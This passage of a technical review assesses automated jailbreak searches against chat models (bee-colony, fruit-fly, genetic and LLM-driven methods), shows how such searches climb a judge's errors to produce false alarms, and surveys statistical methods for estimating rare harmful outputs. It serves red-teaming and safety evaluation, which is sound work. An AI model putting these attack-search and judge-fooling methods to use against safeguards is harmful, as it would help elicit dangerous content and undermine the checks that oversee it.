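The number of queries also understates the cost of a search because it leaves out the cost of the judge. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, recorded every call their search made on five test cases. For each case, the search sent an average of 18.8 queries to the model under test and cost about $0.35, and the judge accounted for 37% of that cost. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, had three judges vote on every reply, and judging took 54% to 72% of their spending.

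### A bee colony that searches over conversations

Liu and colleagues applied a bee-colony search to multi-turn conversations. Each candidate is a sequence of options, one per turn, and starts with at most three options. The writing model phrases each turn and can use the previous reply. A small judge model scores the final reply on a five-level scale, and only the top level counts as a success. The test cases were 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

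The search used five candidates and up to three rounds for the two smaller Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ten candidates and up to five rounds for the other two models. The table compares its success rate with that of the best rival method on each model. The average query counts include only successful searches.

| Model | Bee colony | Best rival | Bee colony's average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
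| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 90% | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96.5% | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 92% | 27.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% | 93% | 10.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 87.9% | 36.6 |

With 100 cases, a rate of 94% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so most of these differences are small relative to the uncertainty. Some of the figures for rival methods also come from a public leaderboard that used a different judge.

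The bee colony averages 26 queries over the five models, against 50 for GOAT and Crescendo, two rival methods that also hold conversations of several turns. The 50 is fixed because both rivals hold ten conversations of five turns on every case, and they succeed if at least one of the ten does. If each conversation had a 20% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed 89% of the time, which is close to GOAT's typical rate. If the program stopped at the first success, successful searches would then take 3.8 conversations on average, or 19 queries. GOAT could therefore need fewer queries than the bee colony, even though the comparison lists it as using almost twice as many.

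A random search by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion is a fairer comparison. It keeps one candidate and changes it at random, and it was the best competing method on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report in *REPRO* that it uses up to 10,000 queries per case and needs token probabilities. The bee colony matched or beat it with far fewer queries and no probabilities. However, the bee colony also searched a different space with the help of a writing model, so the way it moves through that space may have had little to do with its needing fewer queries.

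In each round, the program picks several candidates by tournament selection, each time drawing a few at random and taking the best. It then applies the one-option changes and random restarts described earlier, much like a genetic algorithm without recombination. In the published outline, each altered candidate replaces its parent even if it scores lower, unlike in the standard bee colony algorithm, so the search can lose a promising candidate after one bad change.

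Liu and colleagues support their choice of algorithm with an upper bound on the expected number of rounds,

Σ 1/(ηq)

where the sum runs over the levels still to climb, q is the smallest chance of progress in a round and η is the smallest number of levels gained when there is progress. This is the fitness level method again. The bound would hold just as well for a single hill climber that keeps its progress, so it doesn't favour a colony. It also shows how little climbing the searches can have done. Going from the lowest level to the highest in single steps takes at least four rounds, but the searches on the three smaller models had only three. Successful candidates must have started above the lowest level or skipped some.

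Many successful searches may not have needed to improve on their random starting conversations. If starting lengths of one, two and three turns are equally common, five starting conversations take ten queries on average. That is almost exactly the average for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so many successful searches on that model probably ended with the starting conversations or soon after.

Liu and colleagues did not run the obvious control of drawing the same number of conversations at random from the same options, with the same writing model and judge. They also didn't switch off parts of the algorithm one at a time. Without either test, their results show that the whole system works but not that the bee colony contributes to it.

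### A fruit-fly search that seldom had to move

*Obscure but Effective* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used fruit fly optimisation, another population method. Each candidate combines one option from each of eight lists. Five of the lists have between four and six options each, and those five alone give 3,600 combinations.

The search starts with five candidates that cover the options evenly, then runs for up to five rounds. Each round has two steps, and the program scores all five candidates after each step. The first step shifts every choice a random number of places along its list of options. The order of each list is arbitrary, so the size of a shift has no meaning, just as an average of two kinds of weather has none. The second step copies options from the best candidate found so far, with a probability that rises during the search. If the best score hasn't improved for two rounds,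 a further step makes occasional larger jumps. A full search can therefore score 55 candidates, with five at the start and ten in each round.

The score is

F = 20ρ + K

where ρ is the judge's rating from 0 to 5, and K is 20 if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase and 0 if it does. A score of at least 80 counts as a success. On 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, another public benchmark, the search succeeded every time on all six models.

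The average number of queries was low. If the program stopped at its first success, the averages limit how many searches can have gone past the five starting candidates. On GPT-4o, for example, 50 searches with an average of 1.28 queries used 64 in total, 14 more than the minimum of one each. A search that goes past the starting candidates uses at least six queries, five more than the minimum, so at most two of the 50 can have done so.

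| Model | Average queries | Searches that ended within the starting population |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.12 | At least 49 of 50 |
| Grok 3 | 1.18 | At least 49 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | At least 48 of 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.46 | At least 46 of 50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.54 | At least 45 of 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.38 | At least 37 of 50 |

The starting candidates are random, so the fruit-fly rules played no part in these successes.

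The averages may not count queries. In the published outline, the program scores all five starting candidates before it checks whether to stop, so every search would use at least five queries. Either the actual program stops earlier or the averages count something else, such as rounds. If they count rounds, the true number of queries is several times higher, but most searches on models other than Claude and Qwen3 still ended in the first round.

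The 100% success rates and the query averages also come from different runs. For the query averages, a search stopped once it scored 80. For the success rates, it continued until it scored the maximum of 120 or ran out of rounds. In the runs behind the 100% rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge's average rating was 3.14. A success needs a rating of at least 3, and a score of 120 needs a rating of 5. If all 50 cases succeeded, at most three can have been rated 5, so at least 47 searches must have run for all five rounds, which means about 55 candidates each rather than two or three.

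These failures were also widespread. Prompts the search found on one model worked on another in 76% to 96% of cases, with no further search. Nearly any method finds a failure in this setting, so a tester looking for rare failures learns little from it.

### Would independent draws do as well?

Huang and colleagues tested their method on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by adding its parts one at a time. A fixed writing style alone succeeded on 18% of cases. Adding the eight lists of options raised this to 60%, and adding the fruit-fly search raised it to 100%. The search also tries many more candidates, so the last 40 points may not be due to the search rule alone.

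Suppose the 60% came from one random combination per case, and every new combination has an independent 60% chance of success. Five combinations then succeed with probability

1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99

so a program that drew five at random and learned nothing would succeed on 99% of cases. It would have about a 60% chance of succeeding on all 50. With 55 draws, it would almost certainly succeed on every one.

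The calculation assumes that every case is equally hard and that a failed draw doesn't change the next draw's chance of success, but real cases differ in difficulty. The table shows three ways in which single draws could succeed 60% of the time.

| Random draws per case | Every case has a 60% chance | Half have 90%, half have 30% | 60% always succeed, 40% never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
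| 2 | 84% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 60% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 99% | 60% |

In the last column, extra random draws don't help, so the fruit-fly search would account for all of the improvement. The query averages make this unlikely. At least 37 of the 50 searches on Claude ended within the starting population, so random candidates alone succeeded on at least 74% of cases. But the first column seems too optimistic, because independent draws with a 60% success rate would take 1.67 queries on average, and the fruit-fly search took 2.38. Some cases were probably harder than others, as in the middle column, where ten draws are enough for a 99% success rate.

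Huang and colleagues' appendix contains a direct comparison, on GPT-4o instead of Claude.

| Search rule | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 100% | 1.28 |
| Genetic algorithm | 94% | 4.04 |
| Random search | 90% | 6.10 |

The comparison with random search is the best evidence for the search rule in either swarm study, because the options and the writing model stayed the same. Random search missed five cases that the fruit-fly search solved, and solved none that the fruit-fly search missed. If the two were equally good, a five-to-none split in either direction would occur about 6% of the time.

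The query averages exaggerate the gap because a failed search uses its whole budget. If random search used 40 queries on each of its five failed searches, its 45 successful ones took only 2.3 queries on average. Huang and colleagues do not give the budget for failed searches, so the true average for successful ones could be higher or lower.

At most two fruit-fly searches on GPT-4o went beyond the starting population, so in at least three of the five cases that random search missed, the fruit-fly search must have found the failure among its own random starting candidates. Copying from the best candidate can't explain those cases. Spreading the options evenly over the first five candidates might help a little, and chance might explain the rest, or the two programs might have differed in some other way. Running both several times with new seeds would show whether the difference is real.

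A harder setting would be a better test of the search rules. When Huang and colleagues put one safety filter before the model and another after it, the success rate fell to between 22% and 40% on the three models they tried. That leaves room for a good search rule to do better than the others, but they did not compare the rules with the filters in place.

### When a language model writes the variations

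In both swarm studies, a fixed rule chooses the options and the language model only writes them out. Several methods from 2026 also use a language model to choose what to change. The model reads earlier prompts and replies, then proposes new versions.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's search starts with 24 prompts. In each round, a small writing model rewrites the better ones and combines features of two or three at a time, while a statistical rule favours the kinds of change that have worked before. The three best prompts carry over, which leaves 21 new ones to test. The search found a failure in every test case on all 36 models they tried, but it normally continued until the judge accepted a reply or the program gave up after several restarts. The 100% success rate is therefore less informative than it would be if the search had a small fixed budget.

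Alotaibi and Ahmed kept query records for 211 searches. The median was 24 queries, the size of the starting population, so again more than half of the searches ended before any learning took place. Some of the starting prompts were reused, because the program can include up to eight that succeeded on earlier cases. The average was 161 queries and the longest search took 5,589, so a few hard cases used most of the queries. On GPT-4o mini, with 50 cases from JailbreakBench, the median was 66, which is the starting population plus two rounds of 21, so learning could have affected the results in this group.

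They then removed one component at a time, allowing up to 100 rounds per case and starting without any saved prompts.

| Version | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 98% |
| Kinds of change chosen at random | 88% | 90% |
| No combining of prompts | 90% | 90% |
| Best prompts not carried over | 90% | 94% |
| No analysis of refusals | 100% | 94% |

Choosing the kinds of change at random lowered the success rate by 8 to 12 percentage points. None of the individual differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with 50 cases the test could not have detected them. The full method and each reduced version disagreed on at most six cases, and even a six-to-none split would not have been significant. A test of all five versions together found a difference on GPT-4o mini but not on Llama. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each version only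 once and included no version that used plain repeated sampling with the same number of queries.

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison. The baseline drew 120 samples from a writing model for each case and succeeded if any of them worked. The paper's own method also used 120 samples but updated the writing model's weights during the attack, so that later samples could benefit from earlier scores. The average success rate rose from 55.9% to 72.4%, with gains in every configuration tested. Both methods made the same number of queries to the model under test, but the updates took extra computation that the sample count doesn't include.

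This result limits the argument for independent draws. Repeated sampling still missed 44% of cases after 120 draws, and a method that learned from its scores solved some of those cases. Learning can therefore help with chat models when the cases are hard enough. However, the learning took place inside the writing model, without a swarm.

### Options, writing model or search rule?

Huang and colleagues varied most parts of their system, which gives a rough idea of what each part contributes. The full fruit-fly search succeeded in 100% of cases on each model in this table.

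| Change | Tested on | Success rate after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A different writing model | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94% to 100% |
| A different writing style | GPT-4o | 82% or 86% |
| One of the eight lists removed | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82% to 96% |
| Random search in place of the fruit-fly rule | GPT-4o | 90% |

Removing the most useful list hurt the results more than removing the search rule, although the two tests used different models. Changing the writing style also affected the results more than changing the rule. Replacing the writing model made little difference, even when the replacement was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Huang and colleagues conclude that the results depend on the options, not on which writing model is used.

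Li and colleagues used a genetic algorithm with ten candidates and up to three generations to choose from nine lists of up to 50 options each. The full method succeeded on 90% of cases on OpenAI's o1-mini. Stopping after one generation lowered this to 80%, and leaving out the step in which a language model first rewrites the request lowered it to 50%.

The odd result is the effect of adjusting the mutation rate, the chance of changing each option. In the full method this rate starts at 0.1 and can rise by 0.1 per generation. Switching off the adjustment reduced the success rate from 90% to 60%, well below the 80% of a search with no later generations. Over three generations, the adjustment can raise the mutation rate only to 0.2 or 0.3, and it is hard to see how that could add 30 points. On another model, the success rate was 90% with a fixed mutation rate of 0.2 and 100% with the adjusted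 rate. With 50 cases and noisy replies, some of these gaps are probably due to chance, and the ten-point gain from later generations may be too.

Gautam and colleagues tested how much the search space matters. They used a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs programs, instead of a swarm. The agent edited the program that produced the test prompts, ran it for five minutes and kept the edit if an overall score improved. The score was mostly the share of attempts that succeeded, with smaller weights for variety and coverage. They compared three versions, each giving the agent a different level of freedom. All three started from the same program, used the same judges and writing models, and ran for 30 rounds against GPT-4.1.

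| What the agent could change | Average success per attempt, rounds 18 to 30 | Best round |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and new written templates | 64% | 83% |
| Anything in the program | 79% | 85% |

The first version resembles a swarm with fixed lists because it can only find a better mixture of the options it was given. It improved a little and then stopped. The ability to write new options raised the later average by 18 points. The ability to change the whole program raised that average by another 15 points but the best round by only two, so its main benefit was more consistent results.

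Gautam and colleagues report one run for each version, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. The agent also read detailed results after each round, including the judges' reasons, while a swarm gets only a number. A swarm restricted to the same numerical settings might have done better or worse than the agent. But no search over fixed options, including bee-colony and fruit-fly searches, can reach a prompt that those options don't allow.

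These studies suggest that a tester should first improve the options, then try more random draws, and only then consider a more elaborate search rule. Liu and colleagues similarly list the quality of the option set among their method's limitations.

### Newer models and rarer failures

The bee-colony study tested five models from 2023 and 2024, and the fruit-fly study tested six from 2024 and 2025. Success rates near 100% on these older models don't carry over to their successors.

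Li and colleagues' search succeeded on 92% of cases on o1-mini in their main experiment, but only 54% on GPT-5. In a separate test of newer models, it succeeded on 50% of cases on GPT-5 and 80% on Gemini 3 Pro. Gautam and colleagues found a much sharper drop. They collected 200 successful prompts from a search against four models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and sent them to 11 models. The prompts worked 87% of the time on GPT-4.1 but only 3% on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A second set, from a longer search against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, worked 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 8.5% on GPT-5.2. Gautam and colleagues' rates are for fixed prompts, so a new search on each case could do better.

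The longer search also cost more per success. Against the four older models, the agent found 579 successful prompts for $41, or about 7 cents each. Against the two newer ones, it found 258 for $75, or 29 cents each. The techniques in the starting program succeeded in only 1% to 2% of attempts on the newer models, and most of the later successes came from two techniques the agent added.

A swarm could be useful at rates this low. If each random candidate has a 1% chance of success, a starting population of five contains a success only 5% of the time, and 55 independent draws find one 42% of the time. A search that learned from its scores would have plenty of room to improve on that. At 60% per draw, there is almost nothing left to gain after the first few candidates.

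Whether a swarm would learn anything depends on how the judge scores the other 99% of replies. If they are all flat refusals, the scores can't guide the search. Partial failures can guide it if the options that produced them are worth keeping. Before choosing an algorithm, a tester can check this by scoring 50 random candidates and looking at the spread of scores.

Those 50 candidates also serve as the first stage of the search. On the models in the two swarm studies, they would probably have solved nearly every case. The remaining cases are the ones to use for comparing a swarm with more random draws, a hill climb that changes one option at a time, and a language model that proposes its own changes. All four should use the same judge and the same number of further queries. With 1,000 cases, a 95% success rate in the first stage would leave 50 hard cases, and a difference between the methods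 on those cases would be better evidence about rare failures than any of the success rates near 100%.

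## Confirming a failure and estimating how often it would occur

A search ends with a list of inputs whose outputs the judge has flagged, some of them wrongly. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 produces a real failure, and the judge catches every real failure but also flags 1% of the outputs that are fine. Then 100,000 candidates give 10 real failures and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of the flagged outputs are real failures, even though the judge is right 99% of the time.

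The share of flags that are real is called the judge's precision. It equals

ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of candidates that really fail, s is the share of real failures that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If 60% of candidates fail, as random prompts did in some of the chat-model studies, the same judge has a precision above 99%. False alarms are mainly a problem when real failures are rare.

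### When the search climbs the judge's score

The calculation assumes that the candidates are chosen independently of the judge's mistakes. A search that uses the judge's score breaks this assumption because it keeps whatever scores well, whether or not the score is right. Suppose the judge mistakes refusals formatted as numbered lists for compliance. The first candidate to get such a refusal becomes the best in the swarm, the others copy its options, and the next round contains more numbered refusals. If a real failure needs a rare combination of options and a false alarm needs only a change of format, the search will usually find false alarms first.

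In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a small language model shared a memory of successful attacks, then recombined and altered the best ones over 15 generations. The paper calls this a swarm, though it works more like a genetic algorithm. The swarm made 225 attacks on each of two chat models, and another model judged the replies. One of the researchers then read every flagged reply and counted only those that gave concrete steps for causing harm.

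| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the judge flagged | 137 (60.9%) | 90 (40.0%) |
| Replies the reader confirmed | 103 (45.8%) | 0 |

During the run, the judged success rate against Claude rose from 6.7% to 46.7%, but none of the flagged replies was a real failure. The search had only become better at triggering the judge's mistakes. The judge often gave high scores to structured refusals.

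The zero depends on a strict standard and a single reader, who judged each reply once and kept no record of the individual decisions. Riegler and colleagues also scored all the replies with StrongREJECT, a published set of grading rules that gives some credit for partial compliance. The two graders that scored every reply put Claude at 11.6% and 4.9%, and GPT-4o at 42.7% and 44.0%. The gap between the models therefore remains under a different standard, but Claude's score is no longer zero.

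*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges with human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Every reply in that set had already been flagged by a different judge, so it lacked the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The judges may therefore do better on ordinary replies, but a tester sorting through flagged outputs faces the same kind of selection.

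The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a prompt, and each reply is another chance for a false alarm. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

The correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, so with a precision of 30%, a reported rate of 80% becomes 24%. It can underestimate the true rate when a test case has several flagged outputs, because only one of them has to be a real failure for the case to count as a success. If the judge's errors were independent, five flags would include at least one real failure 83% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged outputs per case instead of stopping at the first. The benefit is smaller if all five share a feature that confuses the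 judge.

### Checking a flagged input

A second judge can remove many false alarms, provided the search did not use its scores. If it also flags 1% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent of the first judge's, only about 10 of the 1,000 false alarms remain. In practice, judges make some of the same errors. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes almost unanimous but wrong, and one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that all the others had misjudged. If the second judge repeats 30% of the first one's errors, 300 false alarms remain alongside the 10 real failures.

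People then have to read the remaining outputs. The tester should write down beforehand what counts as a failure, give each output to two readers who don't know which search produced it, and record every decision. For images, the readers check that the altered photograph still shows a dog. Rounding the colour values when saving can undo a small change, so the readers should look at the saved file and the tester should send that file to the model again.

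Readers should also check some outputs that the judge passed, since it may have missed real failures. Outputs that scored just below the judge's threshold are a better choice for this than a random sample. If the judge missed 10 failures among 99,000 outputs it passed, a random sample of 500 would include any of them only about 5% of the time.

Once people have confirmed that an input made a chat model fail, the tester should resend it repeatedly and count failures among the new replies only. The original failure remains confirmed even if all the new replies are good. If an input fails 1% of the time, the tester needs about 300 new replies for a 95% chance of seeing another failure.

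A swarm that has gathered in one place can return 200 flagged inputs that are all versions of one failure. To group them, the tester can take two inputs and remove the changes that only one of them has. If the shared changes still cause the failure, the two inputs probably belong in the same group. The report should give the number of groups as well as the number of inputs.

After the owner updates the model, the tester should send the saved inputs again, several times each if replies vary. If none fails any more, the update may have fixed the underlying fault or only blocked those inputs. A short new search starting from the old failures helps tell these cases apart.

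### Why a found failure doesn't give a failure rate

A confirmed failure shows that the failure rate is above zero, as long as some user could send that input, but it doesn't show how high the rate is. If 60% of the inputs in a swarm's last round cause failures, that figure doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because the swarm moved toward high-scoring inputs and ordinary users don't choose their inputs that way.

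The failure rate can't be estimated from one input because similar inputs may cause failures at very different rates. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4, an open model, was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A search would tend to find the worst rewording, and a tester who took it as typical would overstate the risk from the original wording by a factor of about 200,000.

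A search that finds no failures is just as hard to turn into a rate. With independent draws, however, if each draw fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n draws is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 such draws without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%. This limit applies to the distribution that the draws came from. Draws from real traffic limit the failure rate, while uniform draws from the search space limit the failure fraction.

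The rule doesn't hold for 10,000 swarm queries, because only the starting positions are independent draws. Suppose failures fill 1% of the search space, all in a corner where the score is no higher than elsewhere. If a swarm of 40 starts at random positions, there is a 67% chance that none of them is in the corner. If the swarm then gathers somewhere else, the other 9,960 queries will miss the failures too. The rule would put the failure fraction below 0.03% when it is 1%. The 40 starting positions support a limit of only about 7%.

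Researchers met the same problem in fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of generated inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that in a guided search, the scores of earlier inputs affect which inputs come later, so the usual statistics need correcting. *STADS* (2018) found that the resulting bias was largest at the start of a run and shrank as discoveries slowed. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, introduced estimators that allow the chance of discovery to rise during the search.

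The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses the Good-Turing estimator for runs that find no fault. The estimator divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs. If 12 behaviours each appeared once in 10,000 inputs, the chance that the next input shows something new is about 0.12%. This estimate can help a tester decide when to stop, but it applies to what the same search would find next, not to what users would encounter. A swarm that has gathered in one region may also stop finding new behaviour long before it has covered the rest.

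### Importance sampling

Sampling real traffic is the simplest way to estimate a failure rate, but a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean draws to rule out. *Importance sampling* needs fewer draws because it tests risky inputs more often than they occur in use and then corrects for having done so. The estimate is

(1/k) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · F(xᵢ)

where the k inputs xᵢ come from the tester's distribution q, p is the distribution of use, and F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

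In the bank example, suppose an earlier search suggests that the chatbot promises refunds to impatient customers who send short questions about credit cards. Such messages make up 0.2% of real traffic. The tester writes 1,000 new messages, 500 of this kind and 500 from the other combinations in their usual proportions. Each message of the first kind gets a weight of 0.002/0.5, or 0.004, and each of the others gets 0.998/0.5, or about 2. If 25 of the first 500 fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.004/1,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a plain sample of 1,000 messages would contain no failures about 90% of the time.

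A single failure among the other 500 messages would add about 0.002 to the estimate, making it 21 times as large. The method works well only when q covers most of the places where failures occur. It also needs the ratio p/q for every input. Here the tester can calculate that ratio from the options alone, because the writing model turns a combination into text the same way under both distributions. The estimate is only as accurate as the tester's figures for how common each kind of customer is, and it assumes that the writing model writes as customers do.

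### Multilevel splitting

A second method, *multilevel splitting*, estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. The tester measures how often an input that has reached one level of the score also reaches the next, then multiplies these rates. In the earlier example, six steps with a 10% chance each gave one in a million, and the tester could estimate that probability without having to observe such a rare event. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the method to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 and mentions its use on self-driving software.

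*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* applied multilevel splitting to image classifiers. The program draws a population of inputs from the distribution of use, scores them and sets the first level at the lowest score among the top tenth. It discards the inputs below that level and copies the survivors to restore the population to its full size. Each copy then takes many small random steps, and the program rejects any step that would bring its score below the level. A further acceptance rule makes the copies follow the distribution of use, restricted to inputs above the level. The program then sets the next level in the same way and repeats the process until the level reaches the score that counts as failure.

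This method keeps a population and favours high scores, as a swarm does, but it also records what share of the population passed each level, and its moves preserve the link with the distribution of inputs in use. It needs only scores, so it works with black-box access.

The same paper tested a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 172 safety rules that the network was known to break for some inputs. Splitting found violations of all 172 rules, including eight for which ordinary sampling found none in 10 billion draws. But splitting ran 1,000 steps on each of 10,000 inputs between levels, or 10 million evaluations, which is easy on a small network but too expensive for most testers who pay per query.

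With 100 inputs and ten steps each, six levels would take about 5,100 queries. Even if ten steps were enough to make the copies independent, the error would typically be about 80% of the true rate. That is accurate enough to tell a rate of one in a million from one in a thousand, while 5,100 ordinary draws would almost certainly find no failures at the lower rate. But the estimate can be far too low if the failures lie where the score is flat or misleading. The true rate may also be zero, and the levels would then never reach failure, so the program stops when the estimate falls below a chosen floor.

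### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the test that later work builds on, which is to estimate how often a random input makes a model rank one particular token first. The three models were tiny, with one, two and four layers. The researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the target tokens' true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls.

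Two of the methods used importance sampling, with gradients to choose inputs that favour the target token. Two others fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and extrapolated to the rare event. The better of these two split each activation into two parts, treated the parts as independent and recombined them to make far more artificial samples than it started with. Importance sampling did best overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

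Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero unless it finds at least one failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to work out by treating the codes as random. Extrapolation could in principle estimate the probability in such cases, although no search could.

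Their tests used inputs whose tokens were independent of one another, and outputs of a single token. The reference values were also uncertain for the rarest cases. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain about four hits on average, so the reference value has a typical error of nearly 50%.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused the test and asked how to score the estimates. Suppose the true probability is one in ten million. One method returns zero, and another returns one in a million, which is ten times too high. The table shows how four error measures score these estimates (lower is better). The last two are versions of the measure they propose, and the values follow from their formula and settings.

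| Error measure | Estimate of zero | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 10⁻¹⁴ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Measure used by Wu and Hilton | Infinite | 1.4 |
| New measure, balanced | About 330 | 3.0 |
| New measure, stricter on underestimates | About 300,000 | 1.4 |

Squared error scores the zero estimate as better, although it is the more dangerous mistake because it hides the risk. Wu and Hilton's measure becomes infinite for that estimate, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a tester wouldn't have those probabilities. The new measure stays finite without this adjustment, and the user chooses how much more an underestimate counts than an overestimate.

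Parulekar and Liu also ran multilevel splitting on the model's activations instead of its inputs. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Splitting came closer to the true values on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. With the balanced measure, it had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. With the stricter measure, extrapolation had the lowest error because that measure penalizes underestimates more heavily. Splitting relied on a fitted distribution of activations, and where that distribution was wrong, some estimates were much too low.

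### Rare replies from chat models

These studies draw random inputs and treat the output for each input as fixed. Angell and colleagues instead fixed the prompt and estimated the chance of a harmful reply, which is the elicitation probability introduced earlier. For 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, they compared the model's most likely reply with 10,000 random replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
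|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could account for part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless replies. The study used StrongREJECT's trained judge, and human readers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rejected many of that judge's flags.

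To avoid drawing 10,000 replies each time, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each by how likely the original model was to give it. This method, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison with ordinary sampling is weak at that level, because 10,000 ordinary replies contain only one harmful reply on average.

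*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes many replies at once and pauses at set points to group partial replies that seem about equally likely to end in failure. The program copies replies in small groups and removes some from crowded groups, but keeps each group's total weight the same. For example, if two partial replies with a weight of 0.005 each become ten, each of the ten gets a weight of 0.001. The program then estimates the failure rate by adding up the weights of the replies that fail. The researchers prove that this estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups, although poorly chosen groups make single runs less precise.

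They first tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, measuring how often it wrote a toxic continuation of one story opening. The table gives results in units of one in 100,000. Each method ran 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. The spread for ordinary sampling follows from the reference rate.

| Method | Average estimate | Typical spread of a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.24 (reference) | 2.9 |
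| Weighted ensemble, using internal activations | 1.25 | 2.1 |
| Weighted ensemble, using scores only | 1.86 | 4.8 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 |

The average of 1.25 is within 1% of the reference, but this is partly luck. The average of 40 runs still has an error of about 26%, and the reference came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million. The spread between runs is more informative, and it shows that the method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision when it used internal activations, but more than twice as many when it used only scores. A tester with black-box access would therefore have done better with ordinary sampling on this opening.

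Liu and colleagues used 1,024 samples per run on Llama 3.1 8B. They estimated a failure rate of 2.2% for a disinformation prompt, against a reference of 2.6%, and 0.31% for a prompt about illegal goods, against 0.25%. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would have been about as precise on the first prompt. On the second, the weighted ensemble's spread was less than half that of ordinary sampling, though the comparison is rough because there were only five runs. The method seems to become more useful than ordinary sampling as failures get rarer.

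The method's samples also remain usable if the definition of failure changes. When the researchers lowered the threshold for a toxic story, the versions that used internal activations gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference at the lowest threshold. The two competing methods gave estimates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. Reusing samples could save a tester many queries if readers revise the standard after seeing the first outputs.

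| Method | What varies | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting on inputs | Inputs | Scores | The score leads towards the failures |
| Wu and Hilton's importance sampling | Inputs | Weights and gradients | The search reaches the important failures |
| Parulekar and Liu's splitting | Inputs | Internal activations | The fitted distribution of activations is accurate |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | Replies to one prompt | Weights | The unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original |
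| Weighted ensemble | Replies to one prompt | Internal activations, or scores and the ability to continue a partial reply | The groups separate promising replies from the rest |

The two methods that examine replies give the risk of failure for a single prompt. To get a failure rate for a chat model, the tester must then average that risk over prompts sampled from the model's usage distribution.

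### Starting an estimate from a swarm's failures

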